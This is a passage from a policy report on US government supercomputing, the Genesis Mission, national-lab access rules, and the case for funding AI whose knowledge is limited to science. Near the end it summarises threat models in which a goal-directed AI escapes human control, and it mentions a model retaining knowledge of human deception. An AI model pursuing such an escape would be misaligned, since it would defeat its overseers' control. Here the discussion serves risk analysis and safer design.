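| 64-bit, general arithmetic | 33.5 teraFLOP/s | 40 teraFLOP/s | 33 teraFLOP/s |
| 64-bit, matrix arithmetic | 67 teraFLOP/s | 40 teraFLOP/s | 33 teraFLOP/s |
| 16-bit, matrix arithmetic | 989 teraFLOP/s | 2,250 teraFLOP/s | 4,000 teraFLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 terabytes/s | 8 terabytes/s | 22 terabytes/s |

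The speed of 16-bit arithmetic quadrupled while that of 64-bit matrix arithmetic halved, as expected from the buying-power argument. Nvidia went further with the B300, a 2025 AI chip that reaches only a little over 1 teraFLOP/s at 64 bits.

The last row of the table makes the picture less bleak. Many simulations spend most of their time waiting for data, and AI customers also want fast memory. Updating one cell of the heated bar takes about five operations and moves about 16 bytes, 8 to read the old temperature and 8 to write the new one. The H200 can move enough data for

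4.8 × 10^12 ÷ 16 × 5 = 1.5 × 10^12

operations a second, or 1.5 teraFLOP/s. The same sum for Vera Rubin gives 6.9 teraFLOP/s. Both are far below the chips' 64-bit limits, so the bar simulation would run about 4.6 times faster on the new chip, although its 64-bit speed has not improved. On the B300, memory would allow 2.5 teraFLOP/s but the arithmetic circuits could only manage about half of that. A code like this one needs some 64-bit hardware, but much less than these chips used to provide.

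Codes that do more arithmetic on each number lose more. A specialist in fluid dynamics raised this problem in a 2026 post on a programmers' forum, *The AI era is pulling FP64 hardware away from scientific HPC*. The specialist uses highly accurate methods that have to resolve very large and very small features of a flow at once. When the specialist raised the concern at an event, other speakers were more optimistic, so people in the field disagree about how serious it is.

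Iterative refinement is one of several ways programmers get precise results from imprecise hardware. A computer that keeps only two digits solves 3x = 1 and gets 0.33. A precise calculation then shows that 3 × 0.33 falls short of 1 by 0.01. The imprecise hardware solves 3y = 0.01 and gets 0.0033, and adding the two answers gives 0.3333. Each round adds two digits, and in a large problem nearly all the arithmetic is done at low precision.

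Stochastic rounding would help with the heated bar. The computer would round 300.001 up to 300.25 once in every 250 steps on average, and down to 300 the rest of the time. The temperature would then rise at the right average rate, although it would fluctuate.

Emulation splits each 64-bit number into several short ones, multiplies the pieces and adds the results. One common version relies on circuits for 8-bit whole numbers. But in the comparison by Dongarra and colleagues, these circuits slow from 4,500 trillion operations a second on the B200 to 250 trillion on Vera Rubin. Programmers can adapt the method to other formats, but they again depend on a choice Nvidia made for other customers.

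Dongarra knows these methods well and had surveyed the hardware trends with four Nvidia engineers in *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024). The 2026 paper recommends using low precision wherever possible and keeping 64-bit arithmetic for corrections and final checks. But somebody has to rewrite the codes, and most scientific teams have short-term funding from several places and cannot risk a whole code on one new hardware feature.

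The warning has proved partly right. Vendors have stopped improving 64-bit arithmetic on their main AI chips, but they still sell hardware that supports it. AMD is making the MI430X, a version of its newest AI chip with much stronger 64-bit hardware, for a new machine at Oak Ridge and for supercomputers in Europe. Demand from several governments can still make such a chip worth producing, though AMD might charge a high price for it or drop it later.

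Dongarra and colleagues also want the government to pay for a new kind of computer that would deliver the same scientific results as today's AI data centers for about a hundredth of the energy. They would measure it in "joules per trusted solution":

energy per trusted solution = total energy used ÷ number of results that pass an agreed check.

For example, if 100 simulations use 1,000 joules each and 80 produce acceptable results, they use 1,250 joules per trusted solution. A learned model might use 10 joules per run, but if only one result in 200 passed the check, it would use 2,000 joules per trusted solution. This measure counts only usable results, whereas Linpack measures only speed. The three call the Genesis Mission a "pragmatic bridge" to the AI era but do not want it to limit the government's ambitions.

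### The Genesis Mission

President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The Secretary of Energy is responsible for it, and Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, leads it. Its best-known goal, to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, is not in the order. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that the goal comes from a Department of Energy press release.

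Doubling in ten years means growing by about 7 percent a year. To track this, the department would need a measure of scientific productivity and a 2025 baseline, and the order provides neither. Counting papers would reward quantity, and important discoveries are too rare for a yearly count to be useful. ASCI's target of 100 teraFLOP/s was a rough estimate, but it came from a specific calculation, and anyone could tell when a machine had reached it.

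The order is more precise about what the department must build. The text in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) gives the platform six parts:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing
- AI agents and other systems for exploring designs and automating research
- predictive models, simulations and design tools
- foundation models for particular scientific domains
- government, company and simulated data
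- automated laboratories and manufacturing equipment

A materials project could use all six. Simulations produce data about a few thousand compounds, and researchers train a model on that data. An agent uses the model to search millions of other compounds, a robotic laboratory makes and measures the most promising ones, and the measurements are added to the data for the next round. ECP's tungsten work already covered the first half of this loop.

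The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific and technical challenges and 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one of them. The first annual report to the President was due on November 24, 2026. All of this was "subject to available appropriations", because only Congress can give an agency money.

The department chose 26 challenges, including fusion, the power grid, nuclear cleanup and nuclear weapons. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal. IFP wants the department to choose a few challenges with measurable results, and to decide whether those challenges or the general platform matters more. Some challenges already have measurable targets. The nuclear energy challenge aims to build reactors twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half. A shorter list would be hard to agree on, since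 the 26 challenges draw largely on existing work at the 17 laboratories and every laboratory has supporters in Congress.

### Lux, Discovery, Solstice and Equinox

The department announced four large machines in October 2025, a month before the order.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main companies | Chips | Schedule announced in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, Oracle, HPE | AMD MI355X | early 2026 |
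| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | AMD MI430X | delivery in 2028, users in 2029 |
| Equinox | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | first half of 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | no date |

Lux and Equinox use chips that were already on sale, so the department could plan to have the machines within months. By the summer of 2026, its plans for the nuclear cleanup challenge relied on Equinox. Discovery, the successor to Frontier, is still at least a year from delivery. None of the four is among the five exascale machines on the November 2026 Top500, although owners of AI machines have little reason to run Linpack, the benchmark used for the ranking.

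AMD valued the Oak Ridge partnership at about $1 billion in public and private money. A department official said at the time that the laboratory would host the computers, the companies would supply the machines and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power. Oak Ridge thus contributes a building, electricity, cooling and expert staff. The arrangement is closer to a lease than to the purchase of Frontier, because a company has invested in the machine and expects to use it. The laboratory gets a computer much sooner than through a normal purchase but has less control over it.

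Solstice's likely cost and power needs show why the department wanted such partners. Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, including the other hardware. At that price, Solstice's 100,000 Blackwell chips would cost $3.5 billion, as much as ECP and all three exascale machines combined, and Blackwell chips are newer and more expensive than those in Colossus. Solstice might need about 200 megawatts if each chip draws 1 kilowatt and the rest of the data center draws as much as all the chips combined. That is ten times the limit Kogge's group set for an exascale computer.

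When complete, Solstice will have the computing power of roughly 230,000 H100s, five times that of El Capitan but only about 1 percent of the world's total in May 2026.

Nvidia said that Solstice and Equinox together would provide 2,200 exaFLOP/s of AI performance. That is 20 petaFLOP/s for each of their 110,000 chips, a speed the chips reach only with 4-bit numbers and under favorable conditions. With the 64-bit numbers used to rate machines for simulation, the B200 in the table above peaks at 0.04 petaFLOP/s, which would give the two machines 4.4 exaFLOP/s, or 1/500 of Nvidia's figure.

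### Where the money comes from

Officials and companies have announced several large sums for Genesis, and much of the total is not money that scientists can spend.

| Announced | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | Energy Department awards, largely to national laboratories |
| July 2026 | over $250 million | Energy Department money for research awards |
| October 2026 | $159 million | 12 larger "Phase II" awards |
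| July 2026 | over $5 billion | commitments by federal agencies |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | AI tools and computing credits from 11 companies |

The first three rows are awards, which total between about $570 million and $730 million, depending on how much the October awards overlap with the July money. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, reports that the first $320 million went to AI projects for science, and IFP describes it as money for building the platform. In July the Department of Energy selected 278 projects, but its announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), says that selection "is not a commitment" to provide funding, because the two sides still had to negotiate.

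*DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) describes the announcement of the $5 billion figure by Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. The figure is made up of commitments, at least some of which depend on future budgets. For example, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the Defense Department said it was on track to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion later. Agencies can also count work they would have done anyway.

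Of the $2.4 billion companies promised, $1 billion came from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). Microsoft's earlier $60 million offer shows what such a contribution can include: $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and support. The credits can be used only for Microsoft's services and probably cost Microsoft less than their stated value. Microsoft also gains users who may become paying customers when the credits run out. The credits are still useful because many projects would otherwise have to spend their grants on computing.

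Congress has provided little new money specifically for Genesis. IFP found that most of the funding came from the department's regular budget, with exceptions that included $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for NNSA in the 2025 tax and spending law. For fiscal year 2027, the President requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support Genesis and build AI supercomputers. By the summer, the House had signaled that it would not include this money, and the Senate was still deliberating. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said the effort will last only if Congress spends more on research and writes Genesis into law.

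### The first year

By October 2026 Genesis had a list of challenges, a consortium of companies and research institutions, and 297 projects. Universities led 168 of the 278 projects the department selected in July, national laboratories led 87 and companies led 19. Companies took part in many more, because large teams had to include one. The winners were to get access to the platform's AI agents, commercial models and laboratory supercomputers.

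The July funding averages about $900,000 per project, but most projects will receive less because one nuclear energy project will receive $60 million over three years. The 12 Phase II awards average $13 million. ECP spent roughly $25 million on each civilian application over seven years. Many small awards are a reasonable way to find out where AI helps, as long as the department then concentrates on the successful projects. ECP also started with short proposals, but it chose about 25 of 150 and kept funding them.

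The Phase II projects mostly address narrow technical problems. One team is building a detailed simulation of SPARC, an experimental fusion device, to improve its operation. Another will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that researchers can train models on it. Others are designing enzymes, chips that survive radiation, and molecules that separate rare-earth metals. The Department of Energy now calls the technology behind all of this "Super Intelligence", a label that reflects politics more than the projects themselves.

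These are plans, and most of the teams had been working for less than five months by December. Gil said in October that the Phase II teams had "already demonstrated what is possible" with AI, but he was referring largely to work they did before the award. The first year's achievement was organizing a program quickly, and it is too early to say whether research has become more productive.

Another complaint is that Genesis takes money from other research. Almeida (2026), on the website of a grant-writing software company, reports that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that their program budgets would fall by about a third. Congress had rejected a proposed 7 percent cut to the Office of Science and kept its funding roughly steady. According to Almeida, the department moved the money to Genesis.

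The source for the size of that cut is weak, but a cut is plausible. If Congress keeps the department's budget flat, the department has to shrink other work to start a large program. The first $320 million was only about 4 percent of the Office of Science's annual budget of roughly $8 billion, but taking much of it from a single field could still do great damage. The department had done something similar before, when it put aside research in mathematics and computer science to pay for ECP.

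In an interview a year after the order, Gil "pushed back" on reports that his office was diverting research funds, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). His call for a larger research budget is consistent with wanting Genesis to add to existing science. But until Congress approves one, Genesis has to compete with other research for the same money. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should be one part of federal research and not a substitute for the work of other agencies.

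### What has changed since ASCI

ASCI's machines also used commercial processors, but the laboratories chose how much memory to pair with them and paid for special networks. For Lux and Equinox, the department accepted chips that AMD and Nvidia had designed for AI companies. AMD's MI355X does 64-bit matrix arithmetic at about half the speed of its predecessor.

ASCI paid companies to develop products that they would not otherwise have made. Some of the support now goes the other way, with companies that already have the products giving Genesis credits and shared machines. This is cheaper for the government and much faster, but the companies decide what to offer and for how long.

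Companies have also led in scientific AI models, and IFP advises the department to consider carefully what a new model would add before paying for one. IFP expects that general language models will not be enough for many of the challenges, which will need specially developed models. The department has an advantage in making these because it owns scientific data and instruments that no company has, from particle accelerators to records of nuclear experiments. These resources also give it some bargaining power, regardless of how many chips it buys.

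Dongarra and colleagues think the government will fail if it just buys whatever hardware is available. They want it to fund risky prototypes, as DARPA did in the 1990s, and expect each to cost tens of millions of dollars, which is well within a laboratory's budget. IFP is more cautious and suggests that the department might do better to coordinate others and reduce their risks than to try to lead in computing by itself. Discovery is the clearest remaining example of the older approach. Oak Ridge is waiting until 2028 for a machine with chips that suit its simulations, although it could have had more AI computing much sooner.

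## What limited the machines to science and weapons work

Livermore tested El Capitan with programs for cosmology, climate, fluid flow and neural networks before using it for weapons work (LeGendre and Bertsch 2025, *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary*). The machine's processors could run all of these programs, and with suitable software they could also train a chatbot.

Four things kept the government's machines to their missions. Congress funded them for a particular purpose, the laboratories gave computing time only to approved projects, and classified computers were on separate networks. These three determined who used the machines and for what. The fourth, and the only one that limited what a running program could do, was that a simulation code could solve only the equations its programmers had put into it.

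### Money for a purpose

Federal agencies may spend an appropriation only on the purposes for which Congress made it. NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing program paid for El Capitan, so the machine must be used mainly for work on maintaining nuclear weapons.

In practice this leaves some room for other work. A team led by Georgia Tech used all of El Capitan to simulate the exhaust of 33 rocket engines, in an arrangement inspired by SpaceX's Super Heavy booster. Scott Futral of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory explains in the laboratory's *Gordon Bell finalist team pushes scale of rocket simulation on El Capitan* (2025) that it supported the work mainly to find out whether the machine was ready. The run helped the weapons program by exposing faults that appear only when the whole computer is busy. This is a good reason, but it would apply equally well to training a large language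 model.

Different missions also share software. NNSA's computing program helped pay for MFEM, a Livermore library for solving physical equations on irregular shapes. Many of the laboratory's national security codes use it, but it is open source, so anyone can use it.

### How a project gets time on Frontier

The Office of Science gives out up to 60 percent of the time on Frontier and Aurora through its INCITE program (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment). Researchers from universities, companies, laboratories and government agencies can apply, regardless of their nationality or who funds them. Awards are usually between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours on each machine. A million node-hours would occupy all 9,408 of Frontier's nodes for about four and a half days.

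A team can first ask for a small startup allocation to test its code. It then writes a proposal of up to 15 pages, with a table listing the code, node-hours, storage and dates for each milestone. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* also calls for measurements of how the code's speed changes as it uses more of the machine. These should come from the code the team will run, not a related one.

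Panels of international experts judge the science in each proposal, and staff at the computing centers judge whether its software is ready. These reviews take about four months. A committee of the centers' managers then chooses the projects, mainly by potential impact. For 2026, it chose 75 projects from 143 proposals, which together requested more than 141 million node-hours, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility.

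Each participating institution must sign a user agreement before its researchers can log in. Companies may keep their results secret if they pay the full cost of the computing. Multiyear projects face an annual review of their milestones and any change in scope.

Projects also have to report regularly. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *OLCF Policy Guide*, which dates from the time of the Titan machine, shows how a center can enforce this. If a quarterly report was a month late, the center stopped accepting the project's jobs. If it was three months late, the center locked out everyone on the project. Teams could also lose unused time. A project with 1,000,000 hours that had used only 50,000 by May 1 could lose 30 percent of the remainder, or 285,000 hours.

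All of this protects well against weak science and wasted computing. But the criteria in INCITE's call for proposals cover the merit of the research, the team and the use of the machine, not what a finished AI model could do. INCITE welcomes AI projects, including language models. In 2025 it gave 770,000 node-hours on Aurora to AuroraGPT, a language model for science that Argonne National Laboratory is developing. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment (INCITE) Program* lists another award of 200,000 node-hours on Frontier for language models for public health surveillance.

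### What users may not do

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *OLCF Policy Guides* limits users to work within the scope of their approved project. Users may not store or process classified information, or work on the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Staff can monitor everything users do and open any file without notice. Users who break the rules can lose their accounts and may face legal action.

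The ordinary rules also exclude personally identifiable information, which rules out most medical records. They do not exclude research just because it involves people, so a properly anonymized dataset would presumably be acceptable. They also do not exclude human writing in general.

Export controls are laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign countries and people. Users must know whether their work falls under these laws, and the laboratory's export control office must approve controlled codes. The center denies access to applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

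However, Oak Ridge can handle some of the data that its ordinary rules exclude. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)* describes CITADEL, a security system that the center first developed for health data from the Department of Veterans Affairs. Approved projects can use it on Frontier to process health records, other personal data and data covered by arms-export rules. Their users log in from approved internet addresses and use a separate file system. Frontier restarts the nodes before and after each job, and the nodes have no internet connection while the job is running.

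The same processors can therefore simulate a jet engine and later analyze medical records. Other centers are stricter. NERSC, the department's computing center at Berkeley, bans personal, health and export-controlled data. The ban is a policy choice, since NERSC's computers could process such data just as well.

### El Capitan's open months

El Capitan spent its first months on an unclassified network. Its manufacturer finished installing the computing hardware in the spring of 2024, administrators got access in June, and outside users followed. Livermore accepted the machine in October and moved it to the classified network in March 2025. Diachin had described this plan in May 2024 as a "brief period of open science" before the machine was used for stockpile work.

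One team that used this period was working on tsunami warnings for the Pacific Northwest. Its leader, Stefan Henneking of the University of Texas, had once interned at Livermore. At a conference in November 2024 he met Tzanio Kolev, the leader of the MFEM project, who suggested trying El Capitan. The team made its record run in the early hours of March 2, 2025, about two weeks before the machine left the open network. The rocket team also got access through earlier work with Livermore researchers. Both projects produced impressive results, but personal contacts seem to have mattered much more for getting access than they would in INCITE.

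Since the move, users have needed a security clearance, and the computer can run codes that contain secret weapons information. Its processors are the same and can still simulate a tsunami. Livermore has a smaller machine of the same type, Tuolumne, for open research (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2025).

Livermore Computing's *Using El Capitan Systems* asks people who use unreleased system software to submit their results for review before making them public, whatever the research is about. This applies even on the unclassified machines.

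### What a code can and cannot do

The tsunami program is an example of a limit that comes from the code. An earthquake moves the seafloor, which changes the pressure in the water above it. The program uses readings from 600 hypothetical pressure sensors to infer how the seafloor moved, then calculates the height of the waves near the coast.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Tsunami Forecasting Goes Exascale* (2026) explains that it describes this movement with 2.4 million points on the seafloor at each of 420 seconds. That makes

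2.4 million × 420 ≈ 1 billion

unknown numbers, and each of them is the speed of one point on the seafloor at one moment. The program does most of its work in advance, so that during a real earthquake it could produce a forecast in 0.2 seconds. It has no equations for how people react to a warning. Running it on a faster computer would make the waves more detailed but would not teach it anything about the people on the beach.

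The government's computers handled information about people quite well when they ran different software. The Exascale Computing Project (2020) supported cancer research that aimed, in part, to extract information from millions of patient records and work out the best treatments. ECP's contribution was CANDLE, a machine-learning program and one of the eleven applications that had to become 50 times more capable.

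ECP also supported Path-BigBird, a language model that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran on Summit to process 2.7 million cancer pathology reports, with the CITADEL security framework protecting the data. The reports were about real patients, so ECP was never restricted to subjects that didn't involve people. Most of its codes dealt with such subjects only because physicists and engineers had written them to answer questions in physics and engineering.

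### OpenAI's models on Venado

The same rules on funding, access and secrecy apply to a language model, but it can be put to more uses than a simulation code. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos with 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine a CPU and GPU. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes it as a shared resource for the three weapons laboratories.

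Venado followed much the same path as El Capitan. It spent its first year on open research in areas such as materials, disease and the power grid, then moved to a classified network. By August 2025 it was running OpenAI's o3. The machine's planned uses include studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). NNSA also mentions analyzing measurements, designing experiments and improving how it runs its facilities.

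OpenAI trained o3 on a very broad collection of human writing before the model was installed on Venado. Only approved people can use it there, and only for national security work. A physicist who asks it about plutonium uses a small part of what it can do. The security around the machine does not remove the rest, including what the model learned about how people argue, persuade and deceive one another.

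The department's later arrangements with AI companies mostly extend this approach. In July 2026 the Department of Energy announced partner commitments to the Genesis Mission worth more than $800 million. According to the department's *About the Genesis Mission*, members of the mission's consortium intend to contribute computing power, expertise and AI tokens, the small pieces of text by which companies measure use of their models. Contributed tokens generally provide use of an existing model.

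General models do suit much of a scientist's work, which consists of reading papers, writing programs and explaining results.

### A model trained on atoms

HydraGNN, an open-source program from Oak Ridge, is a much closer match to the simulation codes. It learns to predict the properties of molecules and materials from the positions of their atoms. *GNN* stands for graph neural network, which works on points and the connections between them.

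The program treats each atom as a point and connects any two atoms within a set distance of each other. Each atom starts with a few numbers that describe its type. A neural network repeatedly updates these numbers using those of the connected atoms, then combines the results into a prediction, such as the energy of the whole structure. A damaged record with atoms in impossible positions would produce false connections, so the researchers must remove such records before training.

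*Automated Data Readiness for Scientific AI* (2026) describes a training set of about 154 million structures from five collections, totaling about 850 gigabytes. The structures come with values from quantum-mechanical calculations. They contain no human writing, and the network cannot process text.

A newer version uses 16 public collections. *Exascale Multi-Task Graph Foundation Models for Imbalanced, Multi-Fidelity Atomistic Data* (2026) reports that the team has released the processed data, the program and the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Oak Ridge therefore has very little control over how people use the model. In principle, someone could use a good model of molecules to look for harmful ones, so rules on a model's use are still needed even when the information it contains about people is limited.

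Because HydraGNN is a restricted model, it cannot read a paper, suggest an experiment or explain its answer. Scientists often want to give instructions in ordinary language, and one INCITE project for 2026 aims to design proteins from written requests. AuroraGPT goes further in this direction, and it shows that a national laboratory can train its own model for science and still produce one that has learned from human writing.

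### What an inspector could check

The arrangements also differ in how easily an inspector could check them.

| Arrangement | What an inspector could verify | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Money for a mission | which program paid for a machine | what each job computed |
| INCITE project | who has computing time, how much and for what stated purpose | what an AI model learned during training |
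| Classified machine | with a clearance, who uses it and what they run | for the public, nearly everything |
| Simulation code | the equations in the program | whether they describe the real world well |
| o3 on Venado | where it runs, who uses it and what they ask | what it knows and what else it could do |
| HydraGNN | the published data, program and weights | whether the weights came only from that data |

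INCITE (2026) publishes a description of each open project. For example, a team from Sorbonne University and Qubit Pharmaceuticals has 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora to simulate how RNA interacts with metals. The team will use the results to train FeNNix-Bio, a specialized model. An outsider can see that this is a chemistry project, but would need the training data to confirm that the model learns only chemistry. The center's staff are better placed to check because they can open the project's files.

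If Los Alamos keeps records of the questions its scientists ask o3, an inspector could check whether they use it only for approved work. The inspector would need OpenAI's help to find out what data the company trained it on, and even a complete list would probably only confirm that the model had learned a great deal about people.

An inspector of HydraGNN could search the data for human writing and read the program to see what kinds of input it accepts. Proving that the weights came only from this data is harder, because the weights contain no record of their origin. The inspector could repeat the whole training, but that would take about as much computing as the original. If the laboratory had saved the model at regular intervals, the inspector could repeat the training between a few randomly chosen saves and check that each run ended close to the next saved version.

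## Whether the same model could fund domain-restricted AI

ASCI worked partly because its circumstances were unusual. Weapons designers had no substitute for the computers, could estimate the computing speed they needed, and had a deadline. They also had test data to check results against, could use processors that industry made for other customers, and received steady funding. A public program to build AI with knowledge limited to science would share some of these advantages.

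| Condition | ASCI | ECP | Science-only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer with no substitute | yes, after the test moratorium | for the largest simulations | mostly no |
| Target that can be calculated | yes, roughly | no, a round number | for single tasks |
| Deadline | about 2005 | none from the science | none |
| Real data to check results | old tests, small experiments | depended on the field | yes, in many fields |
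| Parts shared with a commercial market | processors | processors | chips and software, but not trained models |
| Steady funding | yes | for seven years | no |

### Customers, targets and deadlines

Materials scientists in 2026 can already use general AI models, and the Department of Energy provides such models to winners of Genesis awards. Scientists would need a reason to use a domain-restricted model instead, such as better quality or a lower price.

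However, weapons designers also had a substitute for simulation, nuclear testing, until the 1992 moratorium. That political decision gave ASCI a captive customer, and another could create one for restricted AI. The government could require that any AI that checks reactor designs have no information about the engineers who review its findings, which would apply Kumar and Garrabrant's argument for independent audits. Such a rule would be hard to justify for ordinary research, but it might be reasonable for a few safety-critical jobs.

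A target is easy to calculate for a single task. Suppose a laboratory wants to search a million alloys for a reactor wall, and simulating each one takes 10 node-hours. The search would take 10 million node-hours, or about 45 days on all of Frontier. If the laboratory has only 1 million node-hours, a learned model must rule out at least 90 percent of the alloys without discarding the good ones. Critics could dispute each number, as they could with Livermore's estimate for ASCI. Nobody can calculate a similar target for "AI that does science". The domain restriction also needs a target, because a model can contain more or less information about people.

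Research on alloys or enzymes has no natural deadline either. Some AI safety researchers might treat the arrival of dangerous general systems as the deadline, but nobody knows when that will be. A race against AI companies would also favor whatever is fastest to build, which is unlikely to be a restricted model.

### Data, parts and funding

Science meets the data condition better than ASCI did. The weapons laboratories could not check a prediction with a new nuclear test, but a chemist can usually make the molecule and measure it. Public laboratories have also supplied data for the best-known specialized model, AlphaFold. IFP points out that its developers trained it on the Protein Data Bank, which grew out of a collection of protein structures started by Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some other fields still lack the data or instruments for such a model. Separate tests would also be needed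 to show that a model lacks knowledge about people, because experiments can only show that it is right about molecules.

Restricted AI could share more hardware with the commercial market than simulation does. Simulation codes need 64-bit arithmetic, which chipmakers are neglecting, whereas a restricted neural network runs well on the same chips as a chatbot. However, a restricted program could not save money, as developers often do, by adapting a general model that somebody else has trained. That model would already contain knowledge about people, so the program would have to pay for all of its own training.

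Genesis lacks the steady funding that ECP had. ECP had a settled budget and, according to Kothe, only three federal sponsors over its lifetime, who trusted its leaders but held them accountable. Genesis depends mostly on annual budgets, and Liu (2026) reports in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the agencies leading on AI face significant cuts. The Biden administration's plan for scientific AI, FASST, never got beyond planning, according to IFP.

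### What the same budget would buy

ASCI cost roughly $10 billion in 2026 dollars over a decade, or $1 billion a year. ECP's $1.8 billion is worth about $2.3 billion today, or $330 million a year over seven years. Including the three exascale machines raises this to about $570 million a year over eight years. A program on the same scale would therefore have a budget of between about $330 million and $1 billion a year.

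The cheapest kind of restricted AI is a model for one scientific problem. The 12 larger Genesis awards that the Department of Energy announced in October average $13 million. They cover more than training, so $13 million is a high estimate of the cost of a narrow model.

A language model trained only on permitted scientific text would cost more. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on 550 billion tokens of text. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip. The computing needed grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need

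20,000 × (70 ÷ 6.9) × (15,000 ÷ 550) ≈ 5.5 million hours.

At an assumed $3 an hour, that would cost about $17 million. Equinox, the smaller of Argonne's two new Nvidia machines, could do the work in roughly ten days at the same efficiency.

The staff would cost more than the computing. In 2024 Rick Stevens of Argonne estimated that each of FASST's scientific models would take around 100 people to develop and evaluate, according to AIP. If each person costs $400,000 a year including overhead, a team of 100 would cost $40 million a year.

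AI companies rarely publish what it costs to train their current models, but hardware prices allow a rough estimate. xAI's Colossus, the leading machine in March 2025, cost about $7 billion. If it lasts four years, three months of use costs about $440 million, before electricity and staff. Pilz and colleagues found that the cost of the leading machines was doubling every year. If that continued, three months on a machine from late 2026 would cost about $1.5 billion. Developers also spend heavily on experiments before the final training run.

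| Kind of AI | Approximate cost | Number per year at ECP's $330 million | Number per year at ASCI's $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scientific model | $13 million | 25 | 77 |
| Scientific language model, with 100 staff for a year | $57 million | 5 | 17 |
| One frontier training run | $440 million to $1.5 billion | none | 2 at most |

So even ECP's budget would cover dozens of narrow models or several scientific language models. ASCI's budget could pay for at most one or two frontier training runs a year, with little left for the people to design and test the model. FASST might have ended up near the top of the range. Stevens thought it would need about 2,000 more staff, which would cost $800 million a year at the same rate, and that it could "completely consume" both of the Office of Science's exascale machines.

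A restricted model might not be able to use a frontier budget anyway, because fifteen trillion tokens of purely technical text may not exist. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) notes that all the world's scientific publications are small compared with the datasets behind current language models. Simulations could fill part of the gap. The paper gives the example of the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page of code. A program that knew the rules generated as many practice games as it needed and became better than any human player. The laws of physics are also short compared with their consequences, and DOE has the computers to work out many of those consequences as training data.

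### The case for public money

A public mission can outlast a commercial market. Intel left the supercomputer business soon after ASCI Red, but the weapons program is still buying computers three decades later. A company with a restricted model would have a strong reason to broaden it as soon as customers asked for help with emails or marketing, while a laboratory with a fixed scientific purpose would have less reason to. But the mission itself has to last, and ECP's funding ended when the project did.

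The government also owns data that no company has, and much of it is not about people. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) mentions over 150 petabytes of data from telescopes, landers and satellites. It also describes plans to combine decades of weapons laboratory data with test facilities and supercomputers to qualify new materials. A model trained on such data could be useful even if it were bad at conversation.

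The strongest argument for funding domain-restricted AI this way is that a buyer can demand features most customers do not want. The government got quick switching between secret and open work in ASCI Red and fast 64-bit arithmetic in Frontier's chips. An agency could similarly require that an AI model lack knowledge of people. It would not need a new kind of contract, since IFP notes that the Office of Science already uses "other transactions", flexible agreements that can tie payments to milestones.

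### Scientist AI and other proposals

None of the main proposals in this area is quite a plan for state-funded, domain-restricted AI. The most developed is Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues present as an alternative to AI agents. It combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability, with an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories.

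Suppose two theories about why an alloy cracks fit the data equally well. One gives a new part a 90 percent chance of failing, and the other gives it 10 percent. Scientist AI should estimate 50 percent, whereas an ordinary neural network may settle on one theory and be overconfident. For its next experiment, Scientist AI looks for one in which the theories predict different results, such as testing this part, because the result would help to choose between them.

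Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals of its own to escape human control. Scientist AI has no goals, can only give probabilities, and keeps no memory from one question to the next. But its knowledge can be as broad as its developers like. It is even meant to explain human behavior, partly so that it can warn when another AI's plan might hurt people. Bengio and colleagues call narrow AI an "obvious approach" to the risks but prefer a general system without goals.

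The Scientist AI proposal suggests that specialized models might be enough for now, because most research concerns a single field. A general Scientist AI could also train narrow models that know only about their own fields. This would be cheaper than training them from scratch, but an inspector would have to check what the general model had passed on to them.

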